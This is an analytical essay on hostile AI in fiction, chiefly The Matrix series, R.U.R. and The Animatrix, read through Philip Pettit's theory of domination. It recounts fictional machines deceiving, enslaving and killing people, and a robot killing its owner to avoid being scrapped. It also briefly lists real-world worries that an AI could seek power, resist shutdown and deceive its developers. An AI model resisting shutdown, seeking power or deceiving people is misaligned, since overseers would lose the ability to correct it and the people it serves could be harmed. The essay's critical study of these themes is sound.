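# Malevolent AI in Fiction since The Matrix and the Fear of Amplified Human Domination

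## What does it mean to read a story about hostile machines as a story about human domination?

Hostile-AI fiction consists of stories in which an artificial intelligence (AI) harms, rules or tries to replace human beings. It includes some of the best-known films of the past half-century, such as the *Terminator* series and *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines hold humanity captive inside a simulated world. The term "artificial intelligence" applies loosely in these stories to humanoid robots, spaceship computers and defence networks with no body.

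Critics read these stories in two ways. A literal reading treats a story as a forecast of what real machines may do. In a metaphorical reading, the machine stands for people, institutions or social conditions, so a film about a computer that enslaves humanity may really be about employers, governments or empires. Read metaphorically, much of this fiction is about domination. Political philosophers use that word in a precise sense, which is useful here because several famous fictional machines treat their captives rather well.

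### Hostile machines before 1999

Stories about killer robots are older than computers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces them to Greek legend, where the bronze giant Talos throws stones at invaders off Crete, and finds the model for later tales of rebellion in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). The tyrannical computer took shape on screen between 1968 and 1984. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer wants to control the whole world, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED notes in a short history of the theme. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) does not seek such control. A teenager challenges the Pentagon's defence network to a round of "global thermonuclear war", and the network has not been told that it is only a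 game. Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, runs without human input and starts a nuclear war that kills three billion people. In all four films, people built the machine and put it in charge of something dangerous before it did any harm.

### Domination as unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit, a leading figure in the modern revival of Roman ideas about liberty, argues in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that one agent dominates another in some choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. In this sense, unlike in ordinary speech, an agent can dominate people without pushing them around. Besides using force, an agent can interfere by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it through deceit or manipulation. A credible threat to do any of these also counts as interference.

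Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses to allow it. The employer still decides whether the worker may speak. Roman writers similarly held that a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. Prospect's *Just freedom*, an interview with Pettit, adds the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband denies her nothing but still has power over her.

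Domination in this sense means being subject to a power that one cannot check, whether or not anyone uses it cruelly. A machine that fed, housed and entertained its human wards and never refused them anything would therefore still dominate them if nothing could stop it from changing its policy tomorrow. The wards would not have to know this, since Pettit allows that people may learn only afterwards that they had been living within another's power. If the machine kept them content with a false picture of the world, it would also be interfering with them, because deception is a form of interference.

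Some philosophers think the definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) notes that a gentle giant could overpower the neighbours and a nurse could infect a wound, yet it seems odd to accuse either of dominating anybody. Marilyn Friedman would reserve the word for actual or attempted interference. Defenders of the wider definition can answer that law and custom punish giants and nurses who abuse their power, so it is not unchecked. Fictional machines such as Skynet would still count as dominating, because no court has power over them. Even good intentions would not change this on Pettit's account, since only an external check reduces domination.

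### Three versions of the fear

Stories about domination and machines differ in who holds unchecked power. In some, the machine inherits the human urge to rule. According to *Living Tools*, the robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) imitate human beings chiefly in using lethal force to secure their own supremacy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has voiced the same worry about real systems, telling CNN that a machine much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation "because it will have learned that from us". The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) quotes this remark in *Orga is not Mecha* and objects that Hinton is projecting human vices onto machines.

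In other stories, people who want to rule use the machine as a tool. The conspirators in *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) hide inside a security agency and use an algorithm to identify future opponents to kill. The algorithm has no ambitions of its own, and giving it some would not improve the plot.

The machine can also stand for a system that already rules, such as a market or a bureaucracy. HAL blames a fault on "human error", and *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) cites a reading of HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and use the same excuse.

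Theorists of domination disagree about whether a system can, strictly speaking, dominate anyone. Pettit holds that only agents dominate, though they get their power from laws, customs and institutions. Dorothea Gädeke holds that a structure such as patriarchy dominates even a woman who has avoided every man who might control her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a case that tests both views. In some warehouses, software assigns workloads and cuts the hours of slow workers or dismisses them, and the workers have no way to contest its decisions. Pettit would presumably say that the company dominates the workers through the software. The distinction affects whom the workers should complain about, though it may seem academic to them.

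The worry about *amplified domination* is that AI will extend the reach of the human impulse to control others, either by inheriting that impulse or by serving people who have it. Evidence about what AI could do can count for or against both possibilities. If a film uses a computer to represent the market, though, we have to test its claims by looking at markets, because the film isn't a prediction about computers.

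### Four hopes and four fears

Hostile machines are only part of what people imagine about AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge sorted the hopes and fears in 300 fictional and nonfictional works into four pairs. They argue that each hope brings a corresponding fear with it.

| Hope | Paired fear | How the hope goes wrong |
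|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity | People extend their lives until they are more machine than human and lose their identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence | Machines that take over the drudgery also take the jobs |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising | The power that a people built with AI turns on them |

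Control separates a hope about AI from the corresponding fear. A machine that does all the work benefits the people who direct it and threatens those who don't. Film dialogue also suggests that control is central. At a workshop for the Royal Society project, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif of films about AI.

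Dominance and uprising are closely linked. A group that wants power over its rivals through AI needs a machine strong enough to defeat them and able to act quickly, without asking permission at every step. Such a machine could defeat its owners too, and only their control over it prevents that. Colossus and Skynet, for example, both begin as weapons against a foreign enemy. In Pettit's terms, people hope to hold unchecked power and fear living under it, and a single machine would make both possible.

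The public seems to see a connection between hostile machines and human domination. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented all eight ideas, unpaired and in random order, to 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. They described dominance favourably, as AI strengthening "our military power" with smarter weapons, but 34 per cent of respondents were concerned and 17 per cent excited. Cave and colleagues take this as a sign that people see the same scenario behind the hopeful and fearful versions. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people may not think of the military as theirs or may feel they have no say in what it does. The data cannot rule this out. If so, respondents were worried about people with weapons, whether or not robots revolt.

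The scheme is limited to English-language Western stories, and other traditions differ. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics, to illustrate a tradition in which machines are more often friends or tools. Heffernan makes the more basic objection that the survey groups fiction with non-fiction, ignoring the differences between them and each story's own history. This objection is strong when interpreting a particular work, because a satire and a technical forecast can describe the same robot revolt for opposite purposes. It is weaker against a catalogue of the hopes and fears in circulation, which is mostly what Cave and Dihal set out to make.

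### Machine as device, machine as metaphor

Isabella Hermann, a scholar of science fiction, treats AI in fiction as a *dramatic device*. Drama for a human audience requires characters who want things, so writers give their machines wills, faces and grudges that engineers have not given real ones. A human actor plays Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2015), because the audience has to forget that Ava is a machine, as the young programmer in the film does. Hermann mentions a 2019 German survey in which the best-known fictional AIs included the Terminator, R2-D2 and Agent Smith of *The Matrix*. All the AIs at the top of the list were humanoid, had human traits or had superhuman powers.

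The same machine can also work as a *metaphor*, and Hermann distinguishes two kinds of character. Humanoid robots who long for acceptance stand in for people whom society mistreats or excludes. All-powerful computer systems express the individual's helplessness against structures too large to fight, and films about them often borrow imagery from colonialism and totalitarian states. Hermann's examples of such systems include Skynet, Colossus, the machine rulers of *The Matrix* and VIKI, the central computer of *I, Robot* (2004). VIKI decides that a species given to war and pollution cannot look after itself, and takes control of humanity for its own good. Hermann follows a reading of VIKI as a criticism of moral reasoning that adds up welfare and ignores individuals. VIKI also fits Pettit's description of a benevolent master.

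Hermann therefore argues against literal readings, which give the public and lawmakers a false idea of what the technology can do. A House of Lords committee, in a report Hermann quotes, found the popular picture of AI "light-years away" from a more mundane reality. Literal readings also lead viewers to think of AI as a creature with its own will and stop asking who commissioned the system, who maintains it and who profits, a habit that Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio call "sociotechnical blindness". And they are bad for the fiction, since a film that had to be accurate about computers could convey much less about other subjects.

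Hermann wants to draw attention back to the scoring, nudging, discrimination, exploitation and surveillance that governments and companies carry out with AI. One example is an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from past hiring to prefer men. Another is the use of online workers, mostly in poorer countries, who label data and screen violent material for little pay and with some harm to their mental health. Hermann also warns of machines that imitate emotion convincingly enough to manipulate people for someone else's benefit. In nearly all of these cases, AI serves people who already have power over others. Hermann therefore keeps the fear of domination but redirects it from the machines to the governments and companies that use them.

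A reader can take a story about hostile machines literally without being gullible. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) grants that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful technology, but it also treats fiction as a way for the public to test fears. Some fears look silly once a writer has worked them through, while others that sounded far-fetched begin to seem worth considering. The essay also accepts that AI in fiction is a way of looking at slavery, capitalism and labour. A reader can use the same story to test a fear about machines and to think about human domination.

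One of Hermann's premises is also dated. Hermann wrote in 2021 that "Machines do not have intentions", using the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the scripted robot Sophia as examples. AI models now act as agents that take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out on real computer systems with little supervision. Philosophers can still argue over whether that amounts to having intentions, but literal questions about what a real machine might do in pursuit of a goal are now harder to dismiss. The metaphorical half of the argument is unaffected, because what Skynet stands for does not depend on what computers can do.

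### The machines outside the films

Most of these agents run on a *language model*, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *pretraining*, one stage of its development, the program works through a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, predicting each next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely each time. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a legal contract to a film villain's speech. The training text includes writing about AI, such as plot summaries of *The Terminator* and arguments about whether it could come true.

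*Post-training* covers the later stages of training, when developers shape how the model behaves. They may show it examples of good answers, reward the answers that human or automated judges prefer, or set it tasks such as programming problems and reward success. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a villain's speech as readily as a recipe. Post-training is meant to turn it into a helpful assistant that declines certain requests.

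Researchers use the term *misalignment* when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, whether or not it is malicious. The computer in *WarGames* is misaligned because it tries to win a nuclear war that its owners want to avoid, though it bears them no ill will. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation whose list of dangers Heffernan quotes, describes possible failures of differing severity. In the milder ones, an AI optimises a flawed objective or drifts from its original goals. In the more severe ones, which are much closer to the films, it seeks power, resists being switched off and deceives people.

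Alignment does not protect people from domination. A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator wants is perfectly aligned with its user, but the citizens under it still face a power they cannot check.

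## Who rules whom in The Matrix, and how?

The *Matrix* series consists of four films and a set of animated shorts. Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed *The Matrix* (1999), *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) and *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), and Lana Wachowski directed *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021) alone. *The Animatrix* (2003) collects the shorts, some of which give the history of the fictional world. In that world, machines keep most of humanity captive inside a simulation called the Matrix. Their methods change from deception in the first film to a minimal form of consent in the second and emotional manipulation in the fourth.

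### A simulated city and its police

In the first film, Thomas Anderson writes software in an office cubicle by day and breaks into computers at night under the name Neo. A rebel leader called Morpheus offers him a choice between a blue pill that will return him to his ordinary life and a red pill that will show him the truth. Neo takes the red pill and wakes in a pod of fluid with cables plugged into his body. The year is about 2199. Machines have defeated humanity in a war, and they now grow people in fields and draw energy from their bodies. The captives lie still in their pods while their minds live in a simulated version of 1999. Morpheus defines the Matrix as "control" in the dialogue, which Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)* transcribes.

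The machines rule mainly by deception. The captives do not try to escape because they do not know they are captives. Against the few who begin to suspect, the machines use agents, programs that police the simulation and can take over anyone still connected to it. In a training exercise, Neo glances at a woman in a red dress, looks again, and finds Agent Smith in her place, pointing a gun at his head. Morpheus adds that many captives depend on the system so completely that they will fight to protect it, so the rebels count them as enemies until they are freed.

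On most days the agents leave the captives alone. People in the Matrix go to work, pay taxes and eat in restaurants. The machines still dominate them in Pettit's sense, because an agent can interfere at will. The law of the simulated city gives Neo little protection. When he tells Smith that he knows his rights and wants his phone call, Smith seals Neo's mouth shut.

Smith tells the captured Morpheus that the first Matrix was a perfect world in which nobody suffered, but its inhabitants would not accept it, and "entire crops" of people "were lost." Some blamed the programming, but Smith believes that human beings define reality through misery. The machines then rebuilt the simulation as the late twentieth century, with its offices and traffic. On Smith's account, people kept waking up from the perfect world, and the machines made the change to keep them asleep rather than out of cruelty.

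Smith, the simulation's chief enforcer, is also trapped in it. After sending the other agents out of the room, he confesses that he hates the Matrix, calls it a zoo and a prison, and complains of the smell. He wants the access codes to Zion, the last human city, because once the machines have destroyed it he will no longer have to stay.

Cypher, a member of Morpheus's crew, wants to return to the Matrix. Over dinner with Smith, he admits that his steak does not exist, but says nine years have taught him that "ignorance is bliss". In return for betraying Morpheus, he asks to be rich and important, "like an actor", and to remember nothing. He then murders several of his friends, which makes him easy to dismiss. Asher-Perrin (2016), in *A Myth About Truth, Reality, and Self-Actualization*, regrets that the Wachowskis gave the audience no reason to pity him, especially as both told an interviewer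 they would have taken the blue pill.

Cypher fairly complains that Morpheus promised him the truth but did not describe the ruined planet, the cold ship or the porridge, and that the red pill cannot be undone. His other complaint, that he is no freer on the ship because he only does what Morpheus tells him, is unfair because the crew can argue with orders. When Tank, the ship's operator, decides that they must let Morpheus die to protect Zion, Neo and Trinity refuse and go to rescue him. Cypher's bargain with Smith offers no such protection, because he would forget the deal and not notice if Smith broke it.

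### A choice nobody notices

In *The Matrix Reloaded*, the Architect, the program that designed the simulation, tells Neo a different history of its failures. According to The Matrix 101, a guide to the series, the Architect built a world with death, violence and war after the perfect one collapsed. That world failed too, though it should have worked if Smith were right that people only need misery. Another program discovered that people needed a choice. More than 99 per cent of them would accept the simulation if they had one, even if they perceived it only "at a near unconscious level", a line from the film quoted in *Choice* (O'Connor, 2003). O'Connor, a viewer writing on a personal website, thought this limited form of choice was voting.

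He was joking, but the Architect's arrangement resembles a bad election. The captives choose between options that nobody has described to them, and their choice gives them no control over the machines afterwards. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek had already made a similar comparison in his 1999 essay on the first film, which appears online as No Subject's *The Matrix*. Žižek recalls that Napoleon let the monarchs he conquered keep the appearance of power after they had lost it. He suggests that computers may likewise gradually take power away from everyone while seeming to give them more.

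A small minority still refuses the simulation, and the machines have planned for them too. These people end up in Zion, where they believe they are fighting a war of liberation. The Architect tells Neo that the machines are about to destroy the city for the sixth time and "have become exceedingly efficient at it" (quoted on IMDb). The rebels await a saviour called the One, who appears to be Neo. *Matrix Reloaded, The*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, explains that the One's real function is to reboot the Matrix. He then picks 23 people to found Zion again, according to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes. The rebellion thus gives the discontented somewhere to go, and the prophecy that inspired Morpheus helps the machines maintain the Matrix.

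The Architect then offers Neo two doors. One leads to the reboot and a new Zion. The other leads back to Trinity, whom Neo loves and who is about to die. The Take's *The Matrix Reloaded, Explained* quotes the Architect's warning that this second door also leads "to the end of your species". Neo objects that the machines need people to survive. The Architect replies, as quoted on TV Tropes, that "there are levels of survival we are prepared to accept". He may be bluffing, since the machines have gone to great trouble to keep their captives alive. Neo cannot test this without risking human extinction, but he chooses Trinity anyway.

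An earlier conversation is about machines that people control. Councillor Hamann takes Neo down to Zion's engineering level and observes that these machines keep the city alive while others are coming to kill everyone in it. Neo sees a clear difference, because the people of Zion could switch their own machines off. Hamann agrees, but points out that they would then lose their light, heat and air.

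Zion's pumps do not dominate anyone, since they have no will to impose. But the exchange shows why an off switch is weak proof of control. The people of Zion can turn the pumps off but depend on them too much to do it. The machines have a milder version of the same problem, since killing the people in the pods would mean giving up most of their energy.

In *The Matrix Revolutions*, Neo can bargain with the machines because Smith, who has escaped their control and copied himself over everyone in the Matrix, now threatens them too. Neo agrees to stop Smith in exchange for peace. Afterwards the Oracle, the program that had guided the rebels, asks about the captives who want to leave, and the Architect says that the machines will free them. When she asks whether she has his word, he answers, "What do you think I am? Human?" The joke implies that humans are the ones who break promises, but with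 Smith gone, Neo's side has no way to enforce the machines' promise.

### Rule by feeling

*The Matrix Resurrections* begins some sixty years later with Neo back inside the simulation. He designs video games, takes blue pills and sees a therapist, who is really the Analyst, the program that replaced the Architect. The Ethics Centre's *Nothing But a Brain* points out that Neo could hardly have gone to a less trustworthy person, because the Analyst created the world that Neo suspects isn't real. Whenever Neo comes close to the truth, he takes his evidence to the program that holds him captive, and it treats the evidence as a symptom of mental illness.

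The Analyst controls people through fear and desire, whereas the Architect had relied on mathematics. Game Rant's *The Matrix Resurrections Best Quotes Ranked* discusses the Analyst's line that feelings are "so much easier to control than facts". He brought Neo and Trinity back to life after their deaths in the third film and keeps them close to each other but apart, since their longing makes the other captives produce more energy. Trinity has a husband and children and does not remember Neo. The Analyst therefore exploits the emotions his captives regard as most private.

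Reviewers compared this to social media, and Žižek took the comparison further in The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine. He writes that the Analyst has realised that taking energy from people is less productive than getting them to enjoy the process. Žižek compares this to Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a "metaverse", a virtual world that many people would share and one company would own. He admits at the end that he wrote the review without seeing the film, because he thought it wasn't worth seeing. His essay is therefore poor evidence of what happens in the film, though the comparison with a privately owned world does not depend on the details.

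In the fourth film, humans and machines are also no longer two opposing sides. The machines ran short of energy and fought a civil war, and one faction joined the humans. People and machines now live together in a new city, Io, which is more pleasant than Zion. Being a machine no longer determines whether a character is a ruler or an ally. Niessen (2022) distrusts this reconciliation in *Forget the Red Pill*, arguing that Silicon Valley sells the same dream of humans and machines working in harmony.

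At the end of the film, Trinity remembers who she is, chooses Neo and learns to fly. SlashFilm's *The Matrix Resurrections Ending Explained* describes her as now in control of the Matrix. The Analyst tells the couple that most people will stay because they like his world and want someone to control them. Neo and Trinity thank him for a second chance and set off to remake the Matrix. The captives are still in their pods, and the couple can now rewrite their simulated sky at will. Neo and Trinity seem much kinder than the Analyst, but on Pettit's account their kindness does not end the domination.

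### Who started the war?

Morpheus admits in the first film that "We don't know who struck first, us or them." He is certain only that humans darkened the sky. "The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in *The Animatrix* directed by Mahiro Maeda, presents the missing history as a documentary from Zion's archives. Matrix Resolutions' *Animatrix*, a fan site, summarises the events.

The story starts with B1-66ER, a household robot that kills its owner when he decides to scrap it. In a related comic, B1-66ER explains under questioning, "I did not want to die." Other robots begin to think they have rights too, so people round them up for destruction. The survivors build their own city, 01, and enter the world economy. They do so well that human governments impose a blockade. Machine ambassadors bring the United Nations a proposal for sharing the world economy, but the delegates reject it. War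 follows, and people attack 01 with nuclear weapons.

When people start losing the war, they blacken the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines keep winning and begin to experiment on human bodies in search of another source of energy. Their ambassador returns to the United Nations to accept a surrender. "Your flesh is a relic, a mere vessel," it tells the delegates, and demands that they hand over their bodies. After they sign, the ambassador blows itself up and kills them all. The machines then build the Matrix.

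B1-66ER has many predecessors among fictional servants who turn on their masters, but the short is unusual in how long it delays the machines' villainy. For most of the story people hold power and use it, first to scrap one robot, then to destroy the rest and then to starve their city. The machines ask for terms before they fight. Human beings also create the energy shortage that makes their own bodies worth farming. When the machines finally win, they treat people the way people had treated them, as property to use and dispose of. The short acts out, step by step, the fear that machines will inherit the human urge to rule.

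However, the account may be propaganda. *Matrix Resolutions* argues that the narrator must be a machine. She calls humans "strange and loosely multiplying mammals", which people would not normally call themselves. She describes machines as having "the very spirit of man", and the account's title calls humanity's enslavement a renaissance. The file also omits how long the Matrix has existed. *Matrix Resolutions* argues that this omission is convenient, since each new generation in Zion has to believe that it is the first to go free. In *The Matrix Online*, a later video game, Zion's archive files show signs of tampering.

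None of this is conclusive, since a bitter human historian might write in the same style, and the scenes of experiments on prisoners make the machines look bad. Morpheus, who hates the machines, independently says that people scorched the sky, but the peaceful city, the fair offer and the unreasonable delegates appear only in the archive. If a machine wrote it, those are the parts to doubt, because rulers often claim that the people they rule deserve their treatment. Smith makes a similar argument when he calls humanity a disease and the machines the cure.

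### Readings of the Matrix

Many critics have asked what the Matrix stands for. Žižek compares the film to a Rorschach inkblot test because followers of every school of thought seem to recognise their own ideas in it. In the 1999 essay, he interprets the Matrix as what the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan called the "big Other", which the Wachowskis turned into an actual computer. The big Other is the web of language, rules and expectations that shapes what people take to be real before they make any choices.

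Žižek supports the reading with the film's contradictions. Morpheus tells Neo that his lifelong sense of something wrong, "like a splinter in your mind", shows that the world is false. Smith says almost the opposite, that people accept the world as real only because it is flawed. For Žižek, the two speeches together express a real conflict in late-capitalist life. But this method can hardly fail, since a critic who treats a film's inconsistencies as its truth will find support for a reading in the film's mistakes as well as its successes.

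Individual scenes are a better test, and several support reading the film as a story about capitalism. Booker Horror's *The Matrix (1999, dir. The Wachowskis)* notes that Neo has a manager, Mr Rhineheart, before he meets any machine. Rhineheart, who looks and sounds like Agent Smith, lectures Neo on punctuality and tells him that he has a problem with authority. Cypher, whose name inside the Matrix is Mr Reagan, wants to return to it as somebody like an actor. The essay also compares Smith's talk of suffering to the familiar defence of capitalism that its injustices are part of human nature.

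Other features of the film fit less well. Neo escapes by becoming uniquely powerful, so he can't serve as a model for anyone else. *Booker Horror* concludes that the film's faith in the exceptional individual belongs to the system it seems to criticise. The captives are also unlike ordinary workers, since the machines need them only to stay alive. McAvan (2019), in *I would rather be a cyborg*, offers a closer parallel in social media, whose users supply data and attention around the clock without thinking of it as labour. McAvan prefers the first film to its sequels partly because it blames exploitation on a system. In McAvan's view, the sequels begin to blame an individual once Smith becomes the main villain.

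The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard objected to the film on different grounds. Neo hides illegal software in a hollowed-out copy of Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation*, and Morpheus quotes from the book when he welcomes Neo to "the desert of the real". Before the sequels appeared, the newspaper column *French Philosopher Talks Back to 'The Matrix'* reported Baudrillard's comment, made in an e-mail exchange, that the borrowings came mostly from misunderstanding.

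Baudrillard and Lancelin (2004), the English version of an interview with the journalist Aude Lancelin, contains the objection in full. Baudrillard holds that modern societies have replaced reality with a simulated version of it, so nobody can step outside the simulation and compare the two. He complains that the Wachowskis confused this with Plato's much older problem of illusion. Plato's prisoners mistake shadows on a cave wall for real things, but they can in principle leave the cave. Characters in the first film are likewise either inside the Matrix or out of it, and the pods and the ship are real.

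The objection is correct about the first film but less so about the second. At the end of *Reloaded*, Neo stops attacking machines with a gesture in what is supposed to be the real world. Žižek's *Ideology Reloaded* considers whether this means that the outer world is simulated too, and calls that an easy way out. Baudrillard knew the Architect's speech, which reveals that even the rebels are part of the design, but remained unconvinced. He thought the Matrix could have made such a film, because the system sells criticism of itself as one more product. The success of *Reloaded* gives his view some support, since the film earned more than 700 million dollars and the series belonged to Time Warner.

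If the film followed Baudrillard, nobody could get outside the simulation, so nobody could find out who runs it or what they gain by it. The Wachowskis gave up his central idea and kept a story in which the prisoners can identify their jailers.

Laura Bartlett and Thomas Byers called the film humanist in the title of their 2003 article, *Back to the Future: The Humanist "Matrix"*. An Emory University course essay, *The Matrix*, cites the article in discussing the film and posthumanism. Posthumanist writers doubt that a fixed boundary separates people from their technology. On a humanist reading, the film raises that doubt and then restores an independent self with free will and a real body. Tank boasts that he is "old fashioned, home-grown human", and Trinity's declaration of love brings Neo back from the dead.

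Yet Tank also spends ten hours loading martial arts into Neo's brain and admiringly calls him a machine. The rebels fight by plugging back into the Matrix, and McAvan argues that their power over it comes from turning its own technology against it. The sequels weaken the humanist reading further. Hamann shows Neo how much Zion depends on machines, and in *Revolutions* Neo meets a program, Rama-Kandra, that loves its daughter. By *Resurrections*, freedom no longer requires escaping machines.

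A reading of the film as a story about transgender experience also has detailed support. Both Wachowskis came out as trans women after making the first trilogy. Asher-Perrin points to Smith's insistence on calling Neo "Mr Anderson", which resembles deadnaming, or using a trans person's former name against their wishes. Lana Wachowski said in a 2012 speech that she had planned as a teenager to kill herself in front of a subway train. In the film, Smith holds Neo on the subway tracks as a train approaches and calls him Mr Anderson. Neo answers, "My name is Neo", and breaks free. In an early script, a crew member called Switch was a man in the real world and a woman in the Matrix, but the studio rejected the idea because it thought audiences would be confused.

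In the trans reading of the film, the Matrix rules people by deciding who they are. This reading explains the names and Neo's lifelong unease better than the reading about capitalism does, though it explains less about the energy farms. Asher-Perrin wrote in 2016 that the Wachowskis had never confirmed it. McAvan quotes Lilly Wachowski welcoming the critics who looked back at the sisters' work "through the lens of our transness", and Wachowski told Netflix in a 2020 interview that a trans allegory was the original intention.

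That is strong evidence about how the film came to be made, but it does not rule out the other readings. Rhineheart is still a bad manager, even if he also represents something else. Herbrechter (2025), in *Theory in the Matrix*, observes that the Wachowskis' stated intentions matter, but that a text goes on to acquire meanings beyond them.

### The red pill

The red pill has become a political symbol for two camps that agree on very little else. McAvan recounts that men's rights activists adopted it to describe waking up to a society that feminists supposedly run at men's expense. Incels, an online community of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships, added a "black pill". Niessen traces the red pill's spread as an anti-feminist meme in neo-fascist circles. Trans people, meanwhile, had taken up the red pill as an image of discovering who they were.

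They can share the image because the film is so vague about what is wrong with the world. Morpheus tells Neo that Neo has felt all his life that something is wrong but can't explain it. He says that the Matrix is present at work, in church, on television and when Neo pays his taxes, a list that includes something almost anyone could resent. Viewers who feel cheated can supply their own culprit. They can then use Morpheus's warning about people who defend the system to dismiss anyone who objects as still asleep. A person can use the scheme to describe real oppression or an imaginary conspiracy, and it provides no way to distinguish the two.

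People can therefore apply the picture of hidden rule to different supposed rulers. Its popularity shows that many people suspect they are secretly ruled, but not that any of them are right. According to Niessen, *Resurrections* tries to reclaim the red pill with an openly feminist and queer story. The attempt may have come too late, because antifeminists had been using the phrase for years and could keep using it without the Wachowskis' approval.

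### Why the machines need batteries

The film's explanation for why the machines keep people alive makes little physical sense. Morpheus says that a human body produces more electricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTU of heat. Volts do not measure energy, and he does not say how long the body takes to produce that heat. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, so producing 25,000 BTU, or about 26 million joules, would take roughly three days.

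All of the energy in body heat comes from food, and even a perfect engine running between a body at 37 °C and a room at 20 °C could turn only about 5 per cent of that heat into electricity. The machines would be putting in 100 watts of food to get 5 watts back, and they would also have to power the pods, the pumps and a simulation of the whole world. They feed the dead to the living, but a corpse contains much less energy than the person used up in a lifetime, and no crops grow under a black sky. Morpheus mentions that the machines combine body heat "with a form of fusion", which would have to supply all the net energy.

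Viewers have tried to repair the premise that the machines use humans for energy. One reader commenting on Asher-Perrin's essay suggested that Morpheus is mistaken and that the machines use human brains as computers, which would at least give them a reason to keep minds active. Žižek also dismisses the energy explanation as "meaningless", and proposes that the Matrix feeds on human enjoyment. *Resurrections* later moved some way towards this idea by having captives yield more energy when they feel more.

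Human bodies would make a poor power source, but the battery is an effective image. Morpheus holds one up to show Neo what the machines have made of human beings, and Switch has already called Neo "coppertop", a nickname for a battery, before he knows why. Dino Felluga, whom *Booker Horror* cites, takes this as a comment on the audience, whose own fantasies feed the economy. The machines use people only for their body heat. If they used human brains as computers instead, they would at least value something that people do.

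The plot also depends on the machines needing something from living people. Without that need, machines that had won the war and had a working fusion plant could have killed the survivors or ignored them. They would have had no reason to simulate a city in 1999 for the survivors, or to find out what kind of world people would accept.

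## Why are fictional machines so often slaves in revolt?

The machines of *The Matrix* farm people for energy, but in "The Second Renaissance" people had owned the machines first. The idea that robots begin as slaves is as old as the word "robot", which comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* brought the word to the stage in Prague in 1921, and Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version followed in 1923. The historian Jim Endersby explains in *Robots in Science Fiction* (2022) that *robota* was a form of serfdom in the Austro-Hungarian empire. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* traces *robota* further back, to a word for "slave".

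### Workers made to be cheap

A factory on a remote island makes Čapek's robots from artificial flesh mixed in vats. An engineer, young Rossum, designed them by leaving out everything people do that doesn't help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the best worker is the cheapest one. The price of a robot has fallen from $10,000 to $150 in fifteen years, and each robot replaces two and a half workmen. When Helena refuses to believe that the typist, Sulla, is a robot, Domin orders another robot to take Sulla away and have her cut open. Domin sees no cruelty in this, because "You can't kill machines," and Sulla does not object.

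Domin has idealistic reasons for selling robots. He promises that within ten years they will produce so much that goods will cost almost nothing, poverty will end and nobody will have to serve anybody. Ten years later, Alquist, the company's builder, tells him that the shareholders dream of dividends. Domin answers that he never worked for dividends, and that he wanted to turn humanity into an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves". The plan would be troubling even without shareholders, because it frees people from servitude by making robots serve them.

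Things go wrong well before the robots rebel. American workers smash the robots that compete with them, and people give the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. Newspapers report that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and Helena assumes their commander ordered it. Births also stop, apparently because the world no longer needs people. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments and manufacturers want more robots. Helena, now Domin's wife, begs him to close the factory, but nobody in the outside world demands it. Dr Gall, the head of research, says the public would stone anyone who did, because robots are so convenient.

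The robots therefore serve the human impulse to dominate before they inherit it. Their manifesto calls man a parasite and orders them to spare nobody. As the robots surround the house, the managers argue about who is to blame. Gall confesses that he made a few hundred robots more irritable and more human. Helena admits that she asked him to, hoping that robots and people would understand each other. Busman, the business manager, calculates that Gall altered only one robot in a million, so he blames the number of robots, which he attributes to demand. Alquist blames everyone in the room for destroying mankind in pursuit of profit and progress.

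A year later, Alquist is the last human being alive. The robots spared him because he works with his hands, and then put him to work for them. When he asks why they killed everyone else, their leader, Radius, answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings," and tells him to read history. Radius is excusing murder, and he had already told Helena that he wanted to be "master over people". But newspapers in the second act report that governments had used robots for massacres before any robot organised one, so the play blames both the robots and their masters. English-speaking audiences saw a gentler version. Seton Hill University's *RUR* notes that Selver merged two robots into one character and considerably toned down the ending.

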